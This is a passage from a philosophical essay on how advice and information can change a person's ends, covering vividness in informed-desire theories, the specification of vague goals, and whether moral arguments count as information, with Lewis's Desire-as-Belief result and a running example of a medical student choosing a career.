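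Ana may have known from the start that surgeons work nights but given it no thought. Then a friend describes his own nights on call, and she starts to take night work into account. She would have put the probability of night work at 1 both before and after the conversation, so the friend did not correct any belief she had about night work.

An economist could try to redescribe a change of value as learning by dividing the outcomes more finely. Dietrich and List raise three formal objections. A person who learns by Bayes's rule must already have given some probability to every outcome she later takes seriously, so she could never become aware of a possibility she had not thought of. Learning also narrows down the possibilities, which makes it hard to explain someone who wants the sweet cake whenever she is at a party and the plain one whenever she has just seen her doctor. And a person whose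 preferences changed only through learning would have no need to guard against her own later choices. Yet a man fighting alcoholism may stay out of a bar because he predicts that he will prefer to drink once inside, even though he doesn't expect to learn anything about wine there.

The last objection seems the most important for an adviser. If Ana could predict that a certain speaker would put her off surgery, and she saw that change as learning, she should already be put off. If she would rather not hear the speaker, she may be treating the talk more the way the drinker treats the bar.

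Dietrich and List add that the finer descriptions would credit people with beliefs and preferences about an implausible number of outcomes. But they don't claim to have ruled out stable preferences. One could say that the woman's preferences among cakes as she perceives them stay the same, and that the context changes how she perceives them. They regard the choice between this account and their original one as a question for psychology. Because the weighing relation in their model never changes, the model can represent the woman forgetting about her health, but it can't represent her deciding, with both properties in mind, that sweetness matters more.

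Reminders are awkward for the means-only rule. An adviser who mentions the nights on call, which Ana already knows about, neither corrects a mistake about means nor argues that the nights ought to matter to her. But he could still steer her away from surgery by choosing what to remind her of.

### Deciding what the end was

All these models begin with a person who has preferences among definite options, but many ends are too vague for that. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, describes Aramis, a transport system on which French government bodies and their contractor spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. The passenger would sit down, enter a destination and travel there without changes or stops. A commuter might well say that somebody should build it. Millgram's reply is "build what?", because nobody could ask suppliers to bid on a part until somebody had decided what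 the thing was.

Philosophers call this sort of decision specification. Aurel Kolnai argued in the 1960s that practical deliberation is really about ends. Wiggins (1976), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argued that Aristotle allows for such deliberation, though people often read him as saying that we deliberate only about means. Besides means, such as a cloak for keeping warm or a drug for relieving pain, Aristotle has in mind things whose existence would itself count as achieving the end, wholly or in part, and somebody has to work out what those are. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, treats specification as an alternative both to finding means and to deducing an action from a rule.

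Suppose that Ana, before she ever thought of surgery, wanted to help sick people. She then learns that some researchers prevent a great deal of illness without ever meeting a patient. Her original aim may have been too vague to include or exclude that kind of work. If she now decides that she wants to help people she can meet, she is settling something she had left open, rather than finding a better way to reach her end or replacing it with another. Someone else could learn the same fact, decide the other way, and be no more mistaken than Ana.

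Bradley's framework can represent this. He uses a set of probability and desirability functions to represent a person who has not made up her mind, and each function is one way of making her opinions precise. One of Ana's desirability functions might assign 100 to surgery and 30 to research, and another might assign 60 to surgery and 90 to research. When Ana specifies her end, she discards some of these functions. No number that she was committed to has changed, so it would be odd to call this a change of value, and it need not be a change of belief.

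Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, raises the worry that people will specify their ends arbitrarily, and answers it by reconstructing Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom. A person's other ends, which may conflict, bear on how best to specify any one of them. Ana's wish to live near her family might count against a version of "helping sick people" that would send her abroad. But her other ends may leave several versions open, and an adviser who suggests only one of them has a lot of influence. If he tells her that a good career is basically a secure and well-paid one, she might accept this as what she had meant all along.

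### Asking the person

An adviser who wants to know what kind of change has taken place could ask Ana whether she would say "I was wrong about what it was" or "I no longer care about that". She would presumably give the first answer about the programme, and also about surgery if she had expected to spend her days with patients. Dietrich and List mention a person who, after suffering from gallstones, no longer cares whether food tastes rich. He would give the second answer, because he was never wrong about the taste.

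The question is easy to ask and probably sorts many ordinary cases correctly. But it does not separate means from ends, because a person can be wrong about what an end was like as well as about how to reach it. Some honest answers also fit neither description, such as "I knew, but I hadn't thought about it", which suggests a shift of attention, and "I hadn't decided what I meant", which suggests specification. After her week on the wards, Ana could truthfully give both of the original answers.

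People may also be unreliable about their own reasons. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for one he rejected, and many people fail to notice and explain why they chose the option they had in fact rejected. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2012), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, connect this work with the question of how well people know their own preferences. They also remark that such a swap would not shift a preference for cake over death, so people are perhaps most likely to be wrong about their reasons when their preferences are weak. People may also misstate their reasons for social reasons, since it is often more comfortable to tell others, such as a parent who has paid the fees, that one was misinformed than that one has stopped caring.

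If Ana says she was wrong about how much time surgeons spend with patients, an adviser can check her answer by asking whether she would want a surgical post where she spent most of the day with them. On the numbers above, she should want that post more than she ever wanted surgery in general. If she hesitates, either her values have changed or patient contact was not the feature that mattered, and he could try describing other posts. Her replies would be better evidence than her first answer, but not conclusive, because she would be guessing about jobs she has never done. They also can't settle what he should have told her, because she can only say how her mind has changed after she has heard about the work.

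## Why do theories of informed desire require vivid information?

A man who smokes twenty cigarettes a day may know as much about smoking as his doctor. He can give the approximate odds of lung cancer, he doesn't think he is an exception, and he agrees that he would probably live longer if he stopped. He still smokes. Some smokers like him want to stop and can't, but suppose this man wants to smoke and doesn't much mind what happens to him at seventy. If an informed preference is simply what someone prefers when he believes the relevant facts, this man already has an informed preference for smoking.

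Most philosophers who tie a person's good to informed desires don't want to accept this. They say that the smoker believes the facts but has never properly taken them in. They therefore require information to be vivid, meaning that the person must picture or feel a fact, not merely believe it. This requirement allows information to change what people want for its own sake, as well as how they go about getting it.

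### Lively ideas and violent passions

The smoker fits Hume's account of the passions. In the *Treatise* (2.3.6), Hume claims that people's passions become more violent as their ideas of good or evil become livelier. They want a familiar pleasure more than one they have never tried, even if they admit the untried one is greater, and they want a pleasure they enjoyed recently more than one they have almost forgotten. In the next section, he says that nearness in time has a similar effect. A man takes no notice if you talk to him about "his condition thirty years hence", but he listens if you talk about what will happen tomorrow.

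Hume's main example comes from Greek history. Themistocles told the Athenians that he had a plan that would greatly benefit the city but had to stay secret. They had him explain it to Aristides, whom they trusted. The plan was to burn the ships of all the other Greek states, which lay in a nearby harbour. Aristides reported that nothing could be more advantageous or more unjust, and the Athenians unanimously rejected it. A historian whom Hume cites admired them for this, but Hume was less impressed because they knew the advantage only in general terms. He thought the details would have tempted them much more, so on his account, more vivid information might well have led them to burn the ships.

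Hume complicates matters a little by holding that a belief is nothing but a lively idea related to a present impression, so a smoker who pictures his illness more vividly might just believe in it more firmly. But Hume also says that people can acknowledge that something is valuable and feel very little until an orator describes it. It seems clearer to keep belief and vividness apart, and to say that the smoker assigns the right probabilities to his illness but pictures it faintly.

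Sinhababu (2018), in *Précis of Humean Nature*, turns Hume's claim into a principle he calls Amplification by Vividness, according to which the effects of a desire increase in proportion to how vividly the person senses or imagines its object. Sinhababu means to write but opens Facebook, where his friends' posts are more vivid to him than the long-term benefits of finishing an article. Visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk know that the glass floor will hold them, but hesitate to step onto it because they can see a 2,000-foot drop.

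Sinhababu's *Reply to Symposiasts* (2018) sketches how this would enter a calculation of what someone will do:

motivational force = (baseline strength + amplification) × probability that acting will bring the thing about

Suppose the smoker does care somewhat about his health, with a baseline strength of 12, and thinks that stopping would raise his chance of staying healthy by 0.5. His desire for a cigarette has a strength of 5, and lighting one is certain to satisfy it. If he pictures neither vividly, his motivation to stop is 12 × 0.5 = 6, which is stronger than his motivation to smoke, at 5. Seeing a packet on the table might add 3 to his desire for a cigarette, raising his motivation to smoke to 8. If he then watches a film about emphysema, it might add 8 to his desire for health, raising his motivation to stop to (12 + 8) × 0.5 = 10. His probabilities are the same in all three cases.

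Sinhababu does not think the film has made this man more rational. He holds that vividness helps predict what people do but has no bearing on what it is rational for them to do, so we should judge rationality by the baseline figures alone. Miyazono (2018), in *Vivid Representations and Their Effects*, doubts that one can separate a desire's strength from its effects in this way. If a strong desire is just one with strong effects, the film did strengthen the man's desire for health, much as three or four pints weaken Miyazono's own desire for good beer. Sinhababu answers that there are two measures of strength, which serve different purposes. Either way, the smoker wanted his health all along, and the film has not given him a new end.

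### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt gave vividness a much larger role in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), where he made it part of a test of whether a desire is rational. He called the test cognitive psychotherapy, though it is not a clinical treatment. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person repeatedly represents the relevant information to themselves in an "ideally vivid" way and at an appropriate time. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or be produced by it, and irrational if it would not survive. The person must rely on reflection alone, without rewards, punishments, induced relaxation, the influence of somebody's prestige, or evaluative language.

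Brandt applied the test to intrinsic desires. Sennett remarks that hardly anyone needs persuading that facts affect people's desires for means.

Brandt thought that facts could also affect ends because of how people acquire ends. He relied on the psychology of conditioning, which holds that if something repeatedly accompanies pleasure, the thought of it can become attractive in its own right. A girl whose family praises her whenever she bandages a doll may come to like the idea of treating people, even when nobody is praising her. The attraction may later fade if the pleasure stops coming, which psychologists call extinction, or it may be offset by distress that becomes associated with the same thing.

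Brandt's procedure makes sense if thoughts can have some of the same effects as events. A smoker who tells himself that smoking is bad for him feels no distress that he could come to associate with the idea of a cigarette. He feels some if he imagines in detail what it is like to fight for breath. He should do this when he is about to light up, because the thought of breathlessness has to come close to the thought of the cigarette, and he should do it often, because one pairing rarely has much effect.

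Brandt cited as evidence therapies that change people's behaviour partly by confronting them with facts. Sennett objects that he picked out only the factual parts, and the objection seems fair. If a therapy combines information with encouragement and relaxation exercises, its success doesn't show that the information would have worked by itself.

Sennett also dislikes some of the results. Brandt accepted that some desires may be learned so firmly in childhood that nothing will extinguish them, and that these count as rational. Sennett mentions a man who eats compulsively although he fully understands the danger, and an alcoholic who has lost his family, his job and his friends. If no amount of vivid information would remove their desires, those desires are rational on Brandt's account. Sennett suggests that it might be better to call a desire rational only if the procedure would create or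 strengthen it, and neither rational nor irrational if it would have no effect. That looks like an improvement, but it still means that the most stubborn ends can't be judged by reason, which is roughly what Hume thought about all ends.

### Forecasts and ideal advisers

Henry Sidgwick had proposed a similar requirement about a century earlier, in *The Methods of Ethics*. He suggested that a person's good on the whole is what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of everything they could do and "adequately realised" them in imagination. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) quotes a related passage in which Sidgwick imagines someone with a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what it would be like to get what they desire.

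Sidgwick mainly requires the forecast to be accurate, because a forecast can be wrong. He does not ask anyone to repeat it until it takes effect, or to make it as vivid as possible. A film of a surgeon's worst night could be extremely vivid and still be a poor forecast of Ana's career.

Peter Railton, in two papers published in 1986, added an ideal adviser. He asked what a fully and vividly informed version of Ana would want the actual Ana to want, rather than what Ana would want for herself if she were so informed. The two answers can differ. A fully informed Ana would have no use for a week on the wards, because she would already know what the work was like, but she might want the actual Ana to spend a week there.

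Railton's best-known example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves milk because it reminds him of home. He is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so his better-informed self would want him to want clear fluids instead. Vividness matters little here, since Lonnie wants to feel better and has merely misjudged how. It matters more when a better-informed self has to say which of several careers would suit someone, because a list of true sentences about each career might leave that self with no preference. As Sobel explains, Railton also wanted to avoid any account of a person's good that she would find "intolerably alienating", so what is good for her has to engage something in her, at least once she sees it clearly.

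### Losing an end without learning anything

Suppose Ana has known for years roughly how many patients die whatever the surgeon does. Her adviser now asks her to spend ten minutes every evening imagining that she has to tell two parents that their daughter has died. After a month, the idea of surgery repels her. In expected utility terms, she values being a surgeon less than she did, but all her probabilities are the same.

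Brandt's procedure differs slightly from this, because he would want Ana to dwell on all the relevant information, including the patients who recover. If her wish still disappeared after she had pictured all of it, he would conclude that the wish had been irrational. An adviser who followed the means-only rule would have to leave the wish alone.

One could object that Ana did learn something, namely what it is like to break such news. Sobel would probably agree, since he counts an accurate impression of what an option would be like among the facts about it. That description is reasonable in some cases. But she would then have learned a fact about surgery itself, not about the means to it, so the adviser would still have changed an end.

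Philosophers disagree more about whether vivid information can create an end. In Stephen Darwall's example, Roberta, like the woman who read about a disease, learns that other people are suffering and comes to want to help them. Darwall thinks her beliefs were enough to produce the desire, but Sinhababu takes her shock at what she learned as evidence that she was already averse to suffering. Brandt's theory doesn't depend on who is right, because conditioning requires only that some things already please or distress a person. That person could then come to want something for its own sake that she had never cared about.

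### Facts that move people, and facts that matter

In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper argues that Brandt's idea of relevant information is circular. Brandt counts information as relevant to a desire if it affects that desire, and also holds that relevant information will affect the desire. Piper imagines wanting alcoholic oblivion and reading in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver. On Brandt's account, if the article doesn't change the desire, liver damage is irrelevant to whether the desire is rational, and a friend who complained that the drinker was ignoring relevant facts would be talking nonsense.

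Brandt could answer that reading an article is not ideally vivid, and that the facts are relevant if they would move the drinker once he pictured them properly. This answer works for many drinkers and smokers, but not for one who pictures everything and still wants oblivion. Brandt also has to rule out thoughts that work for the wrong reason. A man who recites irregular verbs whenever he thinks of whisky may well come to want it less, but he learns nothing about whisky from the verbs. To exclude such thoughts, Brandt needs a standard for what bears on a desire other than whether it changes the desire. Piper complains that Brandt offers none, because he wanted his theory to be neutral about values.

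Piper compares the test with Mill's claim that some pleasures are higher than others because people who know both prefer them. Mill could mean that experienced judges recognise the better pleasure, or that their preference makes it better. Piper thinks he meant the first, but that Brandt gave up any such idea. In Brandt's theory, a desire is rational because it survives the test, and nobody keeps it because they recognise that it is rational.

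Another of Piper's criticisms is less convincing. Brandt had tried to keep "some touch with reality" by saying that a desire is irrational only if repeated self-stimulation "would actually diminish it", and not if this is merely conceivable. Piper objects that both conditions are hypothetical, so there is no distinction between them. But we can conceive of a pebble dissolving in water although it would not, whereas sugar would actually dissolve even if nobody ever put it there. Brandt's test is hard to apply in practice, because nobody can be sure which desires would survive until somebody has tried, and few people will spend months trying to get rid of a desire to find out whether it was rational.

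Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, argued that the same fact can be vividly represented in many ways, which may affect a person's desires differently. Suppose that three in every hundred patients die after a certain operation. Ana's adviser could describe one of the deaths at length, or ninety-seven people getting dressed and going home. Both descriptions might be true and fully vivid. If her wish to be a surgeon would survive one but not the other, Brandt's test does not determine whether the wish is rational.

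The natural standard for the right representation is likeness to the experience itself, which works fairly well for a night on call but badly for a death rate of three per cent, because nobody experiences a death rate. Ana could picture all hundred patients in turn, but she would presumably get bored long before the end, and the order in which she pictured them might matter.

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard gave cases in which vivid thought seems to do harm. An honest official might start taking bribes if he dwelt on everything the money could buy. A man who vividly imagined what was going on inside the other diners' bodies might be unable to eat in company. Neither need believe anything false, but it would be strange to conclude that the official's honesty had been irrational or that the diner had been wrong to enjoy eating with friends.

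Brandt could say that the official must also picture the people his corruption would hurt, which might keep him honest. But the victims of corruption are often numerous, distant and harder to picture than a house by the sea. Hume's Athenians would likewise have found it easier to picture an empire than an injustice to several states at once. Sinhababu avoids the problem by ignoring the effects of vividness when he asks what is rational, but this means he can't use vividness to criticise the smoker who doesn't care about being seventy. It seems hard to find a rule under which vivid thought discredits the smoker's desire but not the official's honesty, unless one has already decided which of them would be better off changing.

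### Who could compare the lives?

An ideal adviser has to appreciate many options, and some philosophers doubt that anyone could. Connie Rosati argues in a 1995 article, reviewed by Norlin (1995), that only certain kinds of people can fully appreciate certain lives. Picking liquorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" means choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality from which to prefer either. Sobel had raised a related difficulty in 1994, which is that nobody could know accurately what each of her possible first kisses would be like, because after a few of them she would no longer be new to kissing.

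Rosati also argues that the actual person may not care what her adviser wants. If she lacks empathy, the wishes of a more empathetic version of herself may matter no more to her than a chocolate lover's order matters to someone who hates chocolate.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He adds that a theory could require a person to know everything she is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. This weaker requirement is sensible, but it sets a lower standard for people with little imagination. A smoker who cannot picture his own old age might already meet it.

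In his 2009 paper, Sobel defends idealisation against David Enoch, who had asked why anyone who thinks that desires determine a person's good should look beyond the desires she actually has. Enoch compares idealising desires to maintaining a watch. People replace the battery because there is a correct time for the watch to show, and they would have no reason to if whatever it showed were automatically correct. So it seems that philosophers who improve on people's actual desires must believe in some independent truth about what is good for those people.

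Sobel answers that there is an independent truth, but it concerns what the options are like rather than which is better. A careful test of someone's favourite ice cream would have her clean her palate between flavours and would vary the order, but the tester need not assume that she ought to prefer any particular flavour. If a woman wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but has a false picture of what living with him would be like, then in a sense she wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would have.

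This is probably the best reason for requiring vivid information, but it supports less than Brandt wanted. It is a reason to get an accurate impression of each option, but not to keep repeating that impression until a desire weakens. The ice-cream test may also make comparing options look too easy. Sobel mentions the reply, familiar from Hume's fruit example, that the taster wanted an enjoyable flavour all along, but Ana may have no such settled aim by which to judge a career. Sobel also doesn't claim to have answered his earlier objection about first kisses.

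### Accurate pictures and intense ones

"Vividness" may also not name a single property. Amy Kind argued in 2017 that philosophers should stop relying on the idea. She considered whether vividness might be clarity, but her mental image of her absent husband is less clear than the sight of him, even though it isn't blurred. Vividness can't just be detail, since a person can vividly imagine an empty room. It can't be brightness or strength of colour either, because the murder in *Psycho* is vivid in black and white.

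Langkau (2021), in *Two Kinds of Imaginative Vividness*, agrees that no single property can account for vividness but thinks that two can. A mental image is vivid if it accurately imitates what the person would perceive, at least in some respect. An imaginative experience is vivid if it is emotionally and bodily intense, whether or not it resembles the real thing. Thomas Mann describes snow-covered rocks in *The Magic Mountain* as crouching gnomes, which makes the scene more intense but less like an ordinary walk in the snow. Someone working out whether his boxes of books will fit into a van needs an accurate picture of their sizes, but it doesn't matter if he imagines the boxes in grey.

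This distinction helps to explain why the theories differ. Brandt's mechanism needs intensity, because the distress or pleasure in a thought changes the desire. Sidgwick and Sobel need accuracy about how things would feel as well as how they would look. Gibbard's official has an intense experience when he dwells on the house by the sea, but it may poorly predict what his life would be like if he took bribes and worried about being found out.

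However, an adviser who avoids intensity may describe things inaccurately. A night on call is exhausting and sometimes frightening, and a description too calm to affect Ana's feelings would give her the wrong idea of it.

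## Do moral arguments count as information?

Ana's friend thinks she ought to work where the need is greater. He tells her nothing new about surgery, but after an hour of hearing his argument she may want a different career. Anyone estimating her informed preference has to decide whether his argument counts as one of the relevant facts.

Suppose the friend's argument has four parts. He says that a northern province has one public-health doctor for half a million people, and that children there die of infections that clean water would prevent. He reminds Ana that she has always said a patient's address shouldn't affect their care. He says that people ought to spend their working lives doing the most good they can. Finally, he asks her to imagine being the mother of one of those children.

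The number of doctors and the cause of the deaths are ordinary facts that an adviser can check, as he would check a list of accredited programmes. Every theory of informed desire would admit them, whether they serve an end Ana already has or give her a new one.

Her remark about addresses is different, because the friend got it from her. By pointing out that two of her own views seem to conflict, which she may not have noticed, he gives her a sort of information about herself. She could resolve the conflict by going north, but she could also say that her principle was about how doctors treat the patients who come to them, not where doctors have to live.

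The claim that people ought to do the most good they can is a new moral premise. Cholbi rejects this maximalist view and could still reject it if he agreed with the friend about every figure, so a survey of the province would not settle the matter.

The request to imagine the mother is an emotional appeal, but it may also be accurate, since a death rate leaves out what a child's death is like for a parent. Sidgwick would have wanted Ana to realise this in imagination. If she gives way because she admires her friend, however, or because she doesn't want him to think badly of her, she has learned nothing about public health.

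In real arguments, facts and moral premises are rarely this easy to separate. If the friend says that staying in the city would be selfish, he is describing who would gain and who would lose, and also condemning the choice. Philosophers call words like "selfish" thick. Ana could accept the description without the condemnation, but an adviser who tells her that staying would be selfish has given her a moral premise along with the facts, without saying so.

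Researchers can test whether moral arguments change behavior, but such a trial would not show whether a successful argument worked by informing people.

### Keeping moral premises out

Brandt excluded moral arguments. His procedure allows facts and logic but not evaluative language or the influence of anybody's prestige, so Ana could dwell on the infections as long as she liked but could not tell herself that she ought to do something about them.

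This rule prevents circularity. Suppose a theory defines what is good for Ana as what she would want if she had all the relevant facts, and those facts include what is good for her. If the imaginary, fully informed Ana is told that a career in surgery is good for her, she will presumably want to be a surgeon, and the theory then implies that surgery is good for her. The same reasoning applies if she is told that a career in public health is good for her. Each answer supports itself, so the theory offers no way to choose between them.

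Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, finds a similar problem with Railton's ideal adviser. The fully informed Ana might not care what happens to the actual Ana. The natural fix is to require that the informed Ana be benevolent, but benevolence means aiming at someone's well-being, which is what the theory is meant to define.

Some circular definitions may still be worth having. Garcia (2024), in *Circular Definitions of 'Good' and the Good of Circular Definitions*, argues this about the view that a thing has value if and only if it is a fitting target of certain attitudes. Such a definition could show how two ideas depend on each other. It would be less help to someone deciding which course Ana should apply for, because they would already need to know which attitudes are fitting.

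The circularity objection applies more narrowly than it first seems to. The friend told Ana that she ought to choose public health, not that it would be good for her, and he might admit that she would be happier as a surgeon. A theory that defines only her own good by her informed desires could count facts about right and wrong as information without circularity, as long as it explained right and wrong in some other way. Brandt couldn't do this, because he also defined moral wrongness in terms of what fully rational people would support.

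Leaving out moral premises doesn't make the procedure neutral either. Piper argues in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that Brandt's idea of rational deliberation favours the cognitive over the emotional, and analysis over spontaneity. She doesn't criticise him for this, because she thinks rational discussion depends on such values. A more practical worry is that people already have moral opinions when they start deliberating. Suppose Ana had wanted to be a nurse because her grandmother taught her that a decent woman doesn't give orders to men. Facts about nursing and surgery might never change that belief, and Brandt's rule excludes the moral argument against it.

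### Letting them in

A moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts regardless of what anyone wants or believes, will find the exclusion arbitrary. If it is a fact that Ana ought to go north, she could know everything about hours, patients and infections and still be missing something important. Leaving that fact out of her informed preference would be like leaving out the news about accreditation because it might upset her plans.

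James Griffin took a view of this kind about well-being. Shemmer reports that Griffin held in *Well-Being* (1986) that desires are subordinate to what is good, so it is reasonable to desire something only if it is desirable. A sound argument about what is worth wanting would then correct Ana's desire much as evidence corrects a belief. This avoids the circle because her desires no longer define what is good.

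The drawback is that Griffin needs an account of the good that does not rest on desires. Shemmer thinks the history of philosophy is full of failed attempts to find one, and that despair at these failures led major philosophers from Hobbes onwards to base what is good on what people desire instead.

Shemmer's own argument suggests that an adviser may have little left to say after that reversal. He imagines that someone's fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion, which the facts permit but do not require. The informed self now wants the actual person to convert too, but the actual person could reasonably refuse. Shemmer therefore proposes that an informed self may want for the actual person only what it could justify to that person, or at least to someone the person has reason to trust.

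This works well when a person mistakes a glass of petrol for gin, because he can have the contents tested and he doesn't want to die. It works less well with ice cream. Suppose the informed self has tasted vanilla and prefers it, while the actual person has only ever eaten chocolate. Shemmer argues that tasting vanilla caused the informed self's preference but didn't justify it, unless vanilla serves some end that the actual person has or should have. We can't just reply that vanilla would give him more pleasure, because the desire theory was meant to explain ideas like pleasure and well-being. This leaves very little advice except advice about means. Shemmer, who doesn't welcome this result, concludes that we must give up either the desire theory or our ordinary intuitions about well-being.

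The friend's premise looks more like the conversion than the petrol. A fully informed Ana who had come to accept the maximalist view could explain it to the actual Ana, but she could not show that the facts about the province required it. On Griffin's view, she could add that the work in the north is more worth wanting. She would still have to be right about that, and the actual Ana would need some way to tell whether she was.

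### Would everybody agree in the end?

Michael Smith tried to keep morality objective while tying moral facts to desires. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that something is desirable if all fully rational people would converge on wanting it. A fully rational person, in his sense, has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, deliberates correctly, does not suffer from depression or apathy, and has desires that form a coherent whole. If Smith was right, Ana could learn from a sound moral argument something about what she would want if she were fully rational, and the answer would be the same whatever desires she started with.

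Smith's convergence allows for different tastes, because he treated them as part of a person's circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but everybody can agree that someone who likes wine has a reason to go to a good wine bar. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, thinks this deals neatly with tastes but points out that it leaves much else to explain. He borrows an example from Gibbard, whose dislike of spinach is a taste because he is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it. Gibbard's wish not to be cruel is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would like it. For Smith's convergence to happen, rational people would have to agree on which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then share the ideals.

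Some ideals are personal. A man may want to dress fashionably even if he stops caring how he looks, without thinking that anyone else has to. Ana might want to be a surgeon in this way. She would see it as a choice about what sort of person to be, and might not think a rational stranger would have to choose the same. Sobel argues that becoming fully rational would have to either eliminate all such ideals or show people that reason had dictated them after all.

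Sobel also doubts Smith's evidence that people would converge. Smith had pointed out that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that it helped end some past disputes that looked as deadlocked as present ones. Sobel answers that many of the arguments that produced agreement were factually or logically faulty, relied on religious authority, or addressed people who were in no position to object. Those who came to agree usually already shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing. Smith needed a record of radically different cultures reaching agreement for good reasons. Even that would not be quite enough, because his claim was about all possible rational agents; if only actual people counted, a group could make itself right by killing everyone who disagreed.

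A further difficulty is Smith's claim that without the convergence he hoped for, nobody has any reasons at all. Sobel would then have no reason to pick an ice cream he likes over one that disgusts him, merely because some other rational being wanted something else. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously, and most people probably would too.

A blog post, *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), defends Smith by comparing desires with a priori beliefs, those that people can justify without observation. Smith suggested that such a belief is true if everyone would converge on it after making their beliefs as informed, coherent and unified as possible. According to the post, we have just as much reason to expect convergence in desires as in a priori beliefs. That seems too generous, because mathematicians from very different backgrounds keep arriving at the same theorems, but people have not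 reached similar agreement about how much a person owes to strangers.

Smith has since abandoned the book's argument, which he calls a dead end in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024). People can have coherent, unified desires for very different things, and information restricted to means and ends does not make those desires converge. He had hoped that moral argument would. But an argument is only as credible as its premises, and he found that he couldn't say which premises deserve belief without assuming which ends rational people would share.

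Smith imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each examines the other's premises, finds grounds for rejecting them that satisfy him, and puts his own beliefs and desires in order. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon accepts a morality of duties based on a kind of social contract. In 1994, Smith had said that anyone who went wrong in such a process must be guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he could not say what counts as either without first deciding who was right.

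Smith still thinks that intrinsic desires are open to reasoned criticism. He now starts from the idea that agents, like parasites, can be better or worse by the standard of their kind. A parasite does well if it gets its nourishment from its host, and an agent does well if it knows its world and realises its desires. He hopes to derive moral requirements for every reflective agent from an account of what an ideal agent would be like. This argument may turn out better than the old one, but for now an adviser who relied on it would be using one contested moral theory to estimate what Ana wants.

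### Lewis's result

Suppose the friend does change Ana's beliefs about what is good. That leaves the question of how those beliefs affect what she wants. The simplest proposal is that a rational person wants a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Ana could then treat a moral premise like any other information. David Lewis called this proposal Desire as Belief and argued, in papers from 1988 and 1996, that it conflicts with the standard rules for changing one's mind.

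Let A be "Ana goes into public health", and let G be "it would be good if she did". With desires on a scale from 0 to 1, the proposal is:

V(A) = P(G)

Here V(A) is how much she wants A and P(G) is how confident she is of G. The equation has to hold whatever she learns. Suppose she learns A itself. Lewis uses Jeffrey's formula, which weights each way A could come true by its probability given A. Learning A leaves those weights as they were, so it leaves V(A) as it was. Since V(A) has to match P(G) both before and after, learning A can't change P(G) either:

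P(G | A) = P(G)

So A and G have to be probabilistically independent and stay independent whatever else Ana might learn, but they won't. Suppose she gives each a probability of 0.5 and treats them as independent. Someone she trusts completely then tells her only that at least one of them is true.

| | Before | After learning "A or G" |
|---|---|---|
| A and G | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A but not G | 1/4 | 1/3 |
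| G but not A | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 |

Her confidence in G rises to 2/3, but her confidence in G given A is still 1/2, because the two rows in which A is true remain equally likely. Under the proposal, she should now want A to degree 2/3. If she then learned A, she should want it to degree 1/2, but learning A cannot change how much she wants it.

The difficulty arises for subjectivists as well as moral realists. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) points out that G could just as well mean that A would satisfy Ana's considered desires. If Lewis is right, even a subjectivist can't say that a rational person's desires always match her beliefs about what would satisfy her.

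Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, looked for ways around Lewis's proof, one of which is to change the measure of desire. Lewis's measure depends on what A would be evidence for, whereas a causal measure depends on what A would bring about. The two can differ. For example, if Oswald in fact did not shoot Kennedy, somebody else did, but if Oswald had not shot him, Kennedy would probably have lived. On a causal measure, learning A may change how much one wants it, so Lewis's proof fails at the step that requires this to stay the same.

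In *Counterfactual desire as belief* (2010), Robert Williams shows that on several ways of spelling out the causal measure, a similar proof works for people who know the relevant chances or are certain what causes what. He prefers to question whether a person can learn just any proposition. It is not obvious that someone could learn "A or G" without changing any of her other opinions about what is good.

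Lewis also assumed that G is the same proposition throughout. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that on some views it isn't. If "it would be good" means "I approve of it", then what Ana means depends on her state of mind and can shift with her probabilities. Lewis had noticed this way out and thought it "too easy". Hájek and Pettit find a more respectable version in some theories of what is right. If the right act for Ana is the one with the best expected results by her own estimate, then "right" also depends on her current probabilities, even if what counts as a good result does not.

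The version about approval is a problem for anyone who hopes that moral arguments inform people. If the friend's "it would be good" means only that he approves, Ana has learned something about her friend, and she doesn't contradict him when she replies that it would not be good. Hájek and Pettit answer that they can still usefully argue if they assume that their minds work alike, because a difference in attitude is then a sign that one of them has gone wrong. That may be a fair assumption between friends, but it is uncomfortably close to the convergence that Smith could not establish.

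Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, separate facts about what happens from facts about what is good, and imagine someone who treats the two as independent. She can learn any amount about infections, salaries and her own career without revising her view of what makes things good, and Desire as Belief can hold throughout. The statement "A or G" caused trouble because it mixes the two kinds of fact.

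Bradley and List see no reason why learning A should leave Ana's desire unchanged if A and G are connected. If she trusts her own judgement, finding out that she had gone into public health would be some evidence that it was good, and she would naturally think more highly of it. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* rejects the same step in Lewis's proof on different grounds. In Jeffrey's theory, desirability measures how welcome news would be, and what a person already knows is not news. So as Ana becomes certain of A, its desirability moves towards that of no news at all. The paper still rejects the version of Desire as Belief in which things are simply good or not, but defends versions that allow degrees of goodness.

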